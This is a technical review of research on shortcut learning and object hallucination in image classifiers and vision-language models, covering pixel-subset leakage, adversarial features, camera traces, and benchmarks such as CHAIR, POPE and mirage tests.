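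Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well a network could classify images from ordinary masks. They used attribution methods to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs by importance, then trained a ResNet-18 on only the resulting black-and-white masks. Its best accuracy was almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

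They explain the problem with an identity from information theory. Let C be the label, M the mask and P the picture after masking, and let I stand for the information that two things share:

I(P; C) = I(C; P | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | P)

The left side is the information about the label in the masked picture. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add if you already know the mask. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask adds if you have already seen the masked picture. If every removed pixel is flat grey, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is zero and does not cancel the second. Rong and colleagues therefore hide the mask by filling each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise.

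Hiding the mask lowered accuracy only moderately in the case most like Carter and colleagues' experiment. When Rong and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that one attribution method ranked highest and retrained the network, its accuracy was 76.9% with a visible mask and 72.8% with a hidden one. The mask can contain a great deal of information, but much of it is apparently also present in the colours of the remaining pixels. A network may still detect some of the filled-in areas, so the mask's true effect could be larger than the measured 4 points.

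### Whose accuracy is it?

These masks came from attribution methods, not from backward selection. The direct test of Carter and colleagues' subsets would be to train a network on the pixels' positions without their colours, but they do not report doing this. They did train each type of network on pixels that another type had selected, which provides an indirect test.

| Pixels selected by | ResNet20 trained on them | ResNet18 trained on them | VGG16 trained on them |
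|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| None (full photographs) | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

The accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network learned from them. ResNet20 scores 92.52% on full photographs but 94.88% on the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18. ResNet20 can't have extracted more evidence about the objects from 51 pixels than from all 1,024. ResNet18, normally the better network, drops to 92.53% on ResNet20's pixels. On photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, ResNet20's accuracy rises even more, from 69.4% on full images to 75.1% on ResNet18's pixels, which is almost exactly ResNet18's own score.

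One would expect this pattern if the new networks had learned to infer the selecting network's predictions from the pixels it kept. To limit leakage, Carter and colleagues had the search preserve the predicted label rather than the correct one. This keeps the search from correcting mistakes, but the predicted label is right more than 90% of the time, so a network that infers it will also score above 90%. The label may be encoded in the pixels' positions, their colours or both. A search that keeps the evidence for "dog" and removes the evidence against it leaves a biased sample, even though the remaining pixels are unchanged.

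*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) raises a related objection. Its appendix applies the gradient version of the search to vision transformers, using four randomly selected ImageNet photographs and five randomly selected labels, such as "shovel" and "Australian terrier". For every pairing of photograph and label, the search found a sparse set of the photograph's pixels that produced the label. If a photograph of anything contains a subset of pixels that the network labels "shovel", finding such a subset in a photograph of a shovel is little evidence of how the network recognises shovels.

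Leakage also helps explain why other networks classify the subsets so poorly before they are retrained on them. The ResNet18 that selected the pixels classified 94.8% of the subsets correctly. A second ResNet18 with different random starting weights scored only 25.8%, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. If the selection of pixels encodes the label, another network can't use that information until it has trained on thousands of labelled subsets.

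Unfamiliarity explains part of this gap too. Networks trained only on full photographs score 10% on random pixels and about 50% after training on them, although random pixels contain no coded answer. The second network's 25.8% is also well above chance, so other networks can use some of the evidence in a subset. The subsets probably contain both information about the object, such as colours that suggest sky or grass, and the selecting network's own answer. The 92% does not show how much each contributes.

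*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds on the idea under the name "minimal sufficient pixel sets". *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tries to prevent leakage when a network selects pixels, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses Rong and colleagues' test to guard against it.

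### A training set with the wrong labels

One way to prevent this leakage is to test the new network on ordinary photographs that no other network has altered. When Carter and colleagues tried this, the ResNet20 trained on selected pixels scored 21.0%, while one trained on random pixels scored 38.7%. They point out that full photographs look completely different from the images these networks were trained on. A better experiment would therefore use training pictures that look like ordinary photographs but contain patterns people can't see.

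An adversarial example is a photograph with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these mistakes to non-robust features, which are patterns that are highly predictive but easily reversed.

A toy example shows how an invisible pattern can be so useful. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that a fixed pattern marks each number with a plus or a minus. In photographs of cats, the numbers marked plus are on average 0.5 higher than usual and those marked minus are 0.5 lower, while in photographs of dogs the reverse is true. If the numbers otherwise vary independently by about 20, nobody could see the difference. But a classifier that adds the numbers marked plus and subtracts those marked minus would be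 right about 92% of the time. Changing every number in a cat photograph by 1 against the pattern would reverse the difference, and the classifier would then be right about only 8% of these altered photographs.

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of adversarial examples. They might take a photograph of a dog, change it very slightly so that a network labelled it "cat", and store it with that label, which a person would see as wrong. They trained new networks on these pictures alone, then tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the small changes were only quirks of the first network, the new networks should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

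*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, describes the networks as generalising well to new natural images and calls the results the most surprising so far in this line of work. No network had altered the test photographs, so they could not contain a leaked answer. The patterns that meant "cat" in the training set must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats. This is much better evidence than the sufficient subsets were that networks can use real signals people can't read.

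Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, training networks on pictures with the non-robust features removed. These networks were harder to fool with small changes but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of a normal network's accuracy therefore seems to depend on patterns that people do not see.

### Are they shortcuts?

The published replies mostly accept that the patterns are predictive but disagree about what they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues for distinguishing two kinds of non-robust feature. Some are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything people would recognise. Others look meaningless in isolation but occur together with meaningful features, so a network that responds to them may also be responding to something like the edge of an ear. On this view, many non-robust features may be easier to interpret than adversarial examples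 suggest, and only the artefacts are shortcuts like the grass behind a sheep.

*Deeper Riddle* is more open to the idea that the patterns are useful in their own right. People may miss them because of limited eyesight, or because they can't take in "high-frequency features" (fine detail spread across the whole image). Such a pattern could come from the animal's coat or from the way the camera stored the picture, and using either would raise a model's score on an i.i.d. test.

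*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion. It describes non-robust features as "always noise-like and meaningless to humans" and extracts them from networks trained on labelled pictures, so the patterns may reflect that kind of training as well as the photographs.

Carter and colleagues also searched a network trained to resist small adversarial changes and still found sufficient subsets that made no sense to people, although the leakage objection applies to those subsets too. They had more success with a simpler method, randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. This lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised its accuracy on damaged ones from 69.4% to 75.5%.

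### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image software leave slight traces in a picture, forming patterns that people cannot read and that have nothing to do with the object. JPEG compression, for instance, discards fine detail to save space, and the quality setting determines how much. If photographs of one category tend to come from similar cameras or websites, these traces can help a model predict the label.

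In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for such links in large datasets used to train image encoders. In LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. The researchers measured the links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value for JPEG settings and labels was only 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000.

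Networks trained on the larger version were better at revealing how a photograph had been processed, and the processing interfered more with their recognition of objects. But the two versions differ in many other ways, including size, so the researchers also created a link between processing and label themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one at random to each ImageNet label, and recompressed the training photographs to make several training sets. In one set, every photograph received its label's setting. In another, all the settings were random, and the remaining sets fell between these extremes. The researchers then trained a ResNet50 on each set.

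When the JPEG settings were random, a simple classifier using the network's features identified them little better than by guessing. As the link between label and setting grew stronger, the classifier got better at identifying the setting, as well as resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to anything. Strong links lowered the network's accuracy on the original test photographs but raised it when the test photographs had the same link as the training photographs. The network had therefore learned a shortcut, and the researchers knew what the cue was because they had added it.

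### Whether the traces change the answer

A network could store information about the camera without using it to name objects. Stojnić and colleagues tested this by classifying each photograph according to its nearest neighbours, the training photographs with the most similar features. In one condition, only the training photographs with the correct label had the same JPEG setting as the test photograph. In the other, the photographs with wrong labels had the same setting as the test photograph. The objects were the same in both conditions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the processing. The difference increased with the strength of the link during training.

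In a second test, the researchers used photographs of the same subjects taken with different kinds of camera. They used a network's features to find, for example, the digital camera picture that matched a smartphone picture, and compared the results when the wrong candidates came from smartphones and when they did not. They tested networks that they had trained in the same way as CLIP on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The association between topics and camera settings was 0.396 in one set, 0.255 in another that kept the natural links, and 0.166 in the third. The type of camera interfered with matching most after training on the set with the strongest association. It tended to interfere least after training on the set with the weakest, which also gave the best object recognition.

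The traces can therefore change which object a network's features indicate. But these tests are designed to bring out the effect. In ordinary use, the wrong candidates rarely all share a camera or a JPEG setting with the picture in question. In the ImageNet experiment, weak links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original test photographs, and the natural link in ImageNet is weak.

The problem affects widely used encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the effect in these encoders by adding a small layer trained to hide the JPEG setting while changing the features as little as possible. In training on ImageNet, blurring pictures, changing their colours and converting them to greyscale together made encoders much less sensitive to how a picture was processed and which camera took it. Removing the traces can also do harm. For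 example, it can make some encoders worse at telling generated images from real photographs, which they do well partly because of the traces.

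## Captions that name absent objects: errors of vision and errors of language

A classifier uses only the image, but a captioner also uses the words it has already written. When a caption mentions sheep that aren't in the image, as in the examples Shane found, the error can therefore come from the image encoder or the language model. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing each component separately, but they first need a way to count the errors.

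### Scoring a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has one version for objects and one for sentences:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

The photographs come from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects and written several captions for each picture. A program looks up each word of the new caption in a list of synonyms for 80 kinds of object, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or a human caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary because people leave many objects out of their captions, and annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, so without the human captions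 a correct "table" could count as an error.

One captioner, Neural Baby Talk, described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The scoring program finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in this caption, but the photograph has no bench, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1/1. Another captioner, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects, both present, and scores 0 on both measures. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%.

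CIDEr, a common score for caption quality, measures how closely a caption's wording matches the human captions. It scored the caption with the bench higher than the correct one, 0.87 to 0.54.

### Tables, sinks and beds

Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions in the main test named an absent object, depending on the captioner. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested versions of the captioners trained with reinforcement learning to directly raise their CIDEr score.

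| Captioner | Captions with an absent object, ordinary training | Same, after CIDEr training | CIDEr before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7% | 17.7% | 90.8, 93.0 |
| FC | 15.4% | 14.4% | 95.8, 103.9 |
| Att2In | 10.8% | 12.2% | 102.0, 106.7 |
| TopDown | 8.4% | 13.6% | 107.6, 117.2 |
| TopDown-BB | 8.3% | 10.4% | 113.7, 120.6 |

After this training, CIDEr scores rose for all five captioners. The three that can focus on particular regions of the image also named absent objects more often, while the other two did not. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises false objects too lightly. If so, a captioner can score higher by adding a likely object without good evidence that it is there.

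Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the false objects. Dining tables were the most common false object for almost every captioner, and they often followed the words "sitting" or "top". False sinks often followed "kitchen", and false beds often followed "laying". These shares don't show that a captioner is more likely to be wrong about a table than about a horse, because they also depend on how often it mentions each.

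The false objects tended to appear late in the caption, on average as the sixth word of nine. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the earlier words may have triggered the errors. But English captions usually start with the main subject and end with its surroundings, which are often harder to make out, so errors of vision would probably come late too. It would be useful to compare the positions of correctly named objects.

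Naming an absent object also affects the words that follow. When the researchers blocked TopDown from naming absent objects, the rest of the sentence changed 47.3% of the time. For example, mentioning a cat that isn't in the image could lead the model to mention a chair that isn't there either.

Another test used pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% and FC's from 15.4% to 21.3%, as expected if the models relied on familiar combinations. Neural Baby Talk's rate fell, but its object detector had been trained on the test photographs.

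### Testing the image side and the language side

To look for the source of the errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two extra models. An image model uses the same visual features as the captioner to predict which objects are in the photograph, without writing a sentence. A language model predicts the next word of a caption from the earlier words, without seeing the photograph. For a falsely named object w, they calculated:

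image consistency = P(w | image)

language consistency = 1 / R(w | earlier words)

P is the probability that the image model assigns to the object, and R is the word's rank among the language model's predictions. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's were fork, spoon and bowl. "Fork" therefore ranks first and has a language consistency of 1, so the error looks like one of language.

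The same test would work on the empty hillside. If the image model gives "sheep" a high probability, the visual features alone are enough to produce the mistake. If it gives "sheep" a low probability and the language model ranks the word first after "a herd of", language is the better explanation. If both scores are high, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. High image consistency doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the image model may predict sheep from grass.

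Rohrbach and colleagues compared five versions of TopDown, removing one component at a time. The rate at which these versions named absent objects ranged from 10.8% to 25.7%. Versions with higher rates made errors closer to the language model's predictions, and those with lower rates made errors closer to the image model's. One captioner's errors also resembled the language model's early in training and the image model's later. They conclude that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image.

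Changing only the image encoder provides more direct evidence. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, paired the same kind of language model with eight different encoders. The share of captions that named an absent object ranged from 11.6% to 19.1% on COCO and from 33.5% to 49.9% on NoCaps, a collection with less familiar objects. Two of the encoders were almost the same size but divided the image into patches of different widths. The rate on COCO was 17.9% with patches 32 pixels wide and 14.7% with patches 16 pixels wide. Better visual information therefore prevents some errors, though it may do so partly by correcting a wrong prediction from the language model.

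In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of language in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023. They had it describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "No" about 10% of the time, and separate object detectors tended to support those answers. In these cases the encoder had apparently passed on enough information to reject the object, but the model had still included it in the description. A "Yes" about an absent object is less informative, because either an error of vision or an error of language could lead the model to repeat its mistake.

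Sun and colleagues also fed a finished description back into the model without the image and compared each word's probability with its probability when the image was present. Many probabilities hardly changed, and the image mattered most near the start of each sentence. This test used a single image, and the earlier words already contain information from it. After "a flock of woolly white", a model will predict "sheep" with or without the photograph, even if the photograph does show sheep.

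### Longer descriptions

CHAIR checks only for the 80 kinds of object on its list, so it counts a wrongly mentioned sheep as an error but ignores a wrongly mentioned tractor or rainbow. Its labels are also incomplete, so it can count a correct mention as an error. It ignores wrong colours and objects the caption leaves out, and a caption that names nothing on the list scores perfectly. The list of 139 categories that Dai and colleagues built for NoCaps covers more of what a caption might mention but has the same basic limits.

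The sentence version also depends on caption length. Suppose 5% of the objects a model names are absent from the image and its errors are independent. A caption that names three objects then has a 14% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.95³), and a description that names twelve has a 46% chance. Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between a captioner's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but all their captioners wrote short sentences.

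*Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports CHAIR scores for four open vision-language models that always chose the most probable next word.

| Model | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.7% | 12.1% |
| Shikra | 46.8% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.3% | 14.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 50.9% | 13.2% |

Almost half of the newer models' descriptions named an absent object, compared with 17.7% for LRCN, one of the weakest captioners of 2018. But LRCN had about the same error rate per object named, 12.6%. If errors were independent, the difference could be explained by the newer models naming about three times as many objects per description. InstructBLIP has the worst error rate per description but the second best per object.

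These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current systems name absent objects. Much newer models have been given a different test, which removes the image.

### Questions about no image

Without an image, the encoder has no input, so any object in the answer must come from the language side. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without the images. They call it a mirage when a model describes an image it was not given and shows no sign of doubt.

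The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, lecture notes about the paper, gives rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro answered "BYR 3342" and said the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

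A language model can therefore invent objects and details without input from an encoder. This doesn't show that it would do so when a real photograph contradicts them. The rates also depend on an automatic judge, which checked only whether an answer mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer from general knowledge would count as a mirage even if it contained no visual details.

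Many of the questions also presuppose an image. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" assumes both an X-ray and a fracture, so the test measures how readily a model accepts a false premise as well as how strong its language prior is. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence in the data, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Falsely stating that there was one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces, but the same false statement removed most of this advantage.

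The presupposition is realistic, however. Someone whose photograph of a mole fails to upload will still ask about "this mole". That makes it the right question for testing whether a product is safe, though a neutral prompt would be better for measuring the language prior. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses such a design, with prompts that list only the inputs the model receives. On two of its datasets, the prompts that ask only for an answer contain no hint that anything is missing.

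### Right answers without looking

Other models, like GLM-5.2 in Lee and colleagues' test, can often answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with the images or videos removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio partly reflects lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, which is 71% of the original score. Guessing among five options would give about 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy above that level.

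Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used patterns in the text of the questions and answers, so the benchmark contains a shortcut.

GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models work differently when they treat an image as present, but acknowledge that they infer this from the answers. *Mirage Probes* proposes two mechanisms. A model may answer from patterns in the text alone, or it may form internal representations similar to those that a real image would produce.

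The evidence for this split is still weak. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect mirages from a model's internal activations when it had an image. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. This label would also cover an answer that the model guessed correctly without the image and then confirmed using the image. The researchers also did not test whether changing the activations would change the answer.

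### Blank and mismatched images

Some models do refuse to answer. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) counted explicit refusals on 1,300 questions asked without their images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. These counts may understate the models' caution, because they exclude hesitant guesses.

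A blank image is a slightly different test because the encoder still processes it. In *To See or To Please*, a simple classifier could detect blank images from the activations at every layer of nine models. Yet the models invented answers to questions about these images at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. Information about blankness had reached the language model, so an encoder failure can't explain the invented answers. The researchers caution that the models may not use this information when answering.

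Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested ten open models on 1,000 questions. They paired each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and a wrong image from another field. Across the three unsuitable images, the mirage rate ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models had lower rates, 38.6% at 32 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion.

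These rates are probably too high. The judge, GPT-5.5, compared each answer with a caption of the image the model had received. When people checked 420 answers, they agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels, although the judge had caught almost all the answers that people considered mirages. The prompt's wording affected the rates here too. In a smaller test set, an instruction to answer directly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* similarly tells the model to answer "based on the image" without explanation, which leaves little room to report a problem.

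### Learning to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to look when the question already suggests the answer. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H stand for the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is:

L(without image) − L(with image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

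Suppose the question "What animal is on the hill?" appears often in the training data, and the answer is "sheep" 95% of the time and "cow" otherwise. A model that ignores the image and always predicts those proportions has an average loss of 0.20, so even perfect use of the image can reduce the loss by only that much. If sheep and cows were equally common, using the image could reduce the loss by up to 0.69. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never directly rewards a model for declining to answer.

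The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different mixtures of images. Training on correct images alone raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When they added black images and taught the model to decline them, it declined every black image in the test but still produced mirages for 91.6% of the wrong images. It had learned a new shortcut, declining when the picture is black. Training with all four kinds of image lowered the overall rate to 6.1%.

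Their full method also trains the model to match questions with the right images. The table shows its effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the main test, averaged over four training runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals, correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

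The model still had difficulty with wrong images of the same kind, because it has to check the particular image against the question. Retraining also made it refuse more questions it could have answered. The balance between the two errors varied from run to run. InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 13.5% and refused 6.2% of the correct images after one run, but had a mirage rate of 2.9% and refused 44.3% after another.

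## Whether current vision-language models infer objects from scenes

Earlier words in a caption influence later ones. Asking a model "Is there a sheep in the image?" removes most of this influence, because the model has no half-finished sentence to complete. Naming the sheep may still encourage the model to answer "yes", but the question is the same for every photograph. If the model answers "yes" more often for empty green hills than for empty car parks, the difference must come from the pictures.

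Such a difference could mean that the scene only raises the error rate, say from 1% for car parks to 10% for hills, and the model is still right about nine hills out of ten. It could also mean that the scene alone is enough to make the model report the object, as in Shane's report that Azure named sheep in every such landscape she tried. To show the second, a test would need pictures with no trace of the object, and the model would still have to answer "yes" for most of them.

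### Three ways to choose an absent object

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a test called POPE from such questions. It uses 500 COCO photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ only in the absent objects they ask about. In the random version, these can be any of COCO's 80 kinds of object. In the popular version, they are the dataset's most common objects that the photograph lacks. In the adversarial version, they are the ones that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. For a picture of a table set for dinner but missing a fork, the random version might ask about a zebra, the popular one about a car and the adversarial one about a fork.

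The best of the five models they tested, InstructBLIP, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular one and 74.4% in the adversarial one. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to practically everything and so scored 50% on all three. POPE's main measure, the F1 score, makes this look better than it is. F1 combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of present objects that the model reports:

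F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 66.7%.

The models' answers mostly agreed with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects it had answered "no" about.

The drop from the random to the adversarial version shows that models make more mistakes about objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. It does not isolate the effect of the scene, because the photograph stays the same and the object in the question changes. A fork is also harder to rule out than a zebra because it is smaller and easier to overlook among plates. The popular version only partly controls for how common an object is, since common objects also accompany many others. The drop also does not show where the association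 came from. Xiao and colleagues, in *Not Blind but Silenced*, treat the adversarial version as a test of language priors, and a model could have learned from text alone that forks go with plates.

### Objects the annotators missed

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested 17 more recent open models. The table gives error rates for five of these models, calculated from the paper's counts using POPE's original labels. The first three columns show how often each model said an absent object was present.

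| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 4.0% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.2% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 16.9% |

All the models still made several times as many false reports in the adversarial version as in the random one. The models with the fewest false reports tended to miss the most real objects, so part of the difference between models is how readily they report an object.

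Some of the objects that models were marked wrong for reporting were in the image. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all the labels. In the random version of POPE, 0.3% of the objects counted as absent were present and 1.3% were too unclear to judge. The figures were 2.6% and 4.4% in the popular version, and 2.2% and 7.3% in the adversarial one. An object that usually accompanies others, such as a strip of carrot in coleslaw or chairs behind a tennis player, is more likely to be present without the annotators noticing it. The labels for present objects were worse, with 9.3% wrong, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and 13.8% unclear.

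Correcting the labels narrows the gap between the versions. InternVL2.5-78B's rate of false reports rises from 0.8% to 2.0% in the random version, because some of its answers had matched wrong labels. Its combined rate for the other two versions falls from 6.0% to 4.8%. The gap shrinks from 5.2 points to 2.8, so wrong labels accounted for almost half of this model's apparent tendency to falsely report plausible objects more often than random ones.

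Label errors matter even more for stronger systems, because they make fewer mistakes of their own. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that decides whether one look at an image is enough to answer a question. By POPE's original labels, 234 of the system's single-look answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were for unclear cases, which leaves 56 real mistakes.

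### A bear in place of a skier

Researchers have to change the picture to isolate the effect of one object on the recognition of another. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one object in a COCO photograph with another that rarely appears alongside the remaining objects. In their illustration, a bear replaces a person while the skis remain. The background also stays, so the test mainly measures how much a model depends on which objects usually appear together.

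For each object to be replaced, a program picks another object that will stay in the picture and lists the objects that appear with it least often. Gemini, a Google model, chooses the most suitable replacement from the list and writes a description of the new picture. A segmentation model outlines the old object, and an image generator fills a slightly enlarged outline to match the description. After discarding bad results by hand, the researchers had 1,387 edited pictures from 757 photographs.

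They describe the edit as a causal intervention. Objects that often appeared together in the training data influence both what a typical photograph contains and what the model expects to find in it. Changing the photograph while keeping the question breaks this link. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average causal effect of the edit on answers to a question Q is:

effect = E[Y | do(X = edited image), Q] − E[Y | X = original image, Q]

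E stands for the average, and "do" marks a change that the researchers made themselves. They derive three measures from this framework:

companion loss = accuracy on the companion before the edit − accuracy after it

absent-object gain = accuracy on absent objects after the edit − accuracy before it

miss rate = 1 − accuracy on the new object

The companion is the skis. The absent objects often appear with the replaced object but are not in the picture, so a model influenced by co-occurrence should report them less often once that object is gone. The last measure is officially called the counterfactual object hallucination rate, although it counts real objects that the model misses. The table also shows how often each model missed the companion in the original photograph.

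| Model | Companion missed before edit | Companion loss | Absent-object gain | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1% | 4.5 points | 1.1 points | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2% | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0% | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 10.2% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2% | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4% |
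| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1% | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |

Every model lost some accuracy on the companion, but usually only 2 to 5 points. Some of this loss may come from the editing rather than the missing partner, because the enlarged outline can cut into the skis or spoil the area around them. Replacing the person with a different person would show how much damage the editing does. The researchers acknowledge editing flaws and checked that the new object resembles what it should be, but that check does not cover the condition of the skis.

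The gain on absent objects was close to zero for most models, but Kimi-VL's rate of false reports fell from 24.8% to 14.6%. All the models received the same pictures, so flaws in the pictures alone can't explain why the gain was so much larger for Kimi-VL than for LLaVA-OneVision.

Six of the nine models missed the out-of-place object less often than they had missed the ordinary companion in the unedited photograph, perhaps because the new objects are larger and clearer. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, citing Qwen2.5-VL's high miss rate for out-of-place objects. But this model missed companions slightly more often, so it may simply tend to answer "no". InternVL2.5-8B is the model most likely to have real difficulty with unusual combinations, since it missed 29.3% of the new objects and only 11.1% of the companions.

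### Streets with and without fire hydrants

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) compares unedited photographs of different scenes while asking about the same object. For example, it tests whether Llama 3.2 reports a fire hydrant more often in streets than elsewhere. When a hydrant was present, the model recognised it in 96% of street scenes and 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

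GPT-4 first suggests up to 32 things that often appear near the object, such as a road or a kerb. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable suggestions, including parts of the object itself. A detector called OWLv2 then searches every photograph for each suggested cue, and the program ranks the photographs by the detector's confidence. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask the model about the object in three different wordings. They do this separately for photographs with the object and without it. For each group, the gap is:

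gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share of "yes" answers without it

For every object and model, they report the cue with the largest gap. The table shows the averages for COCO.

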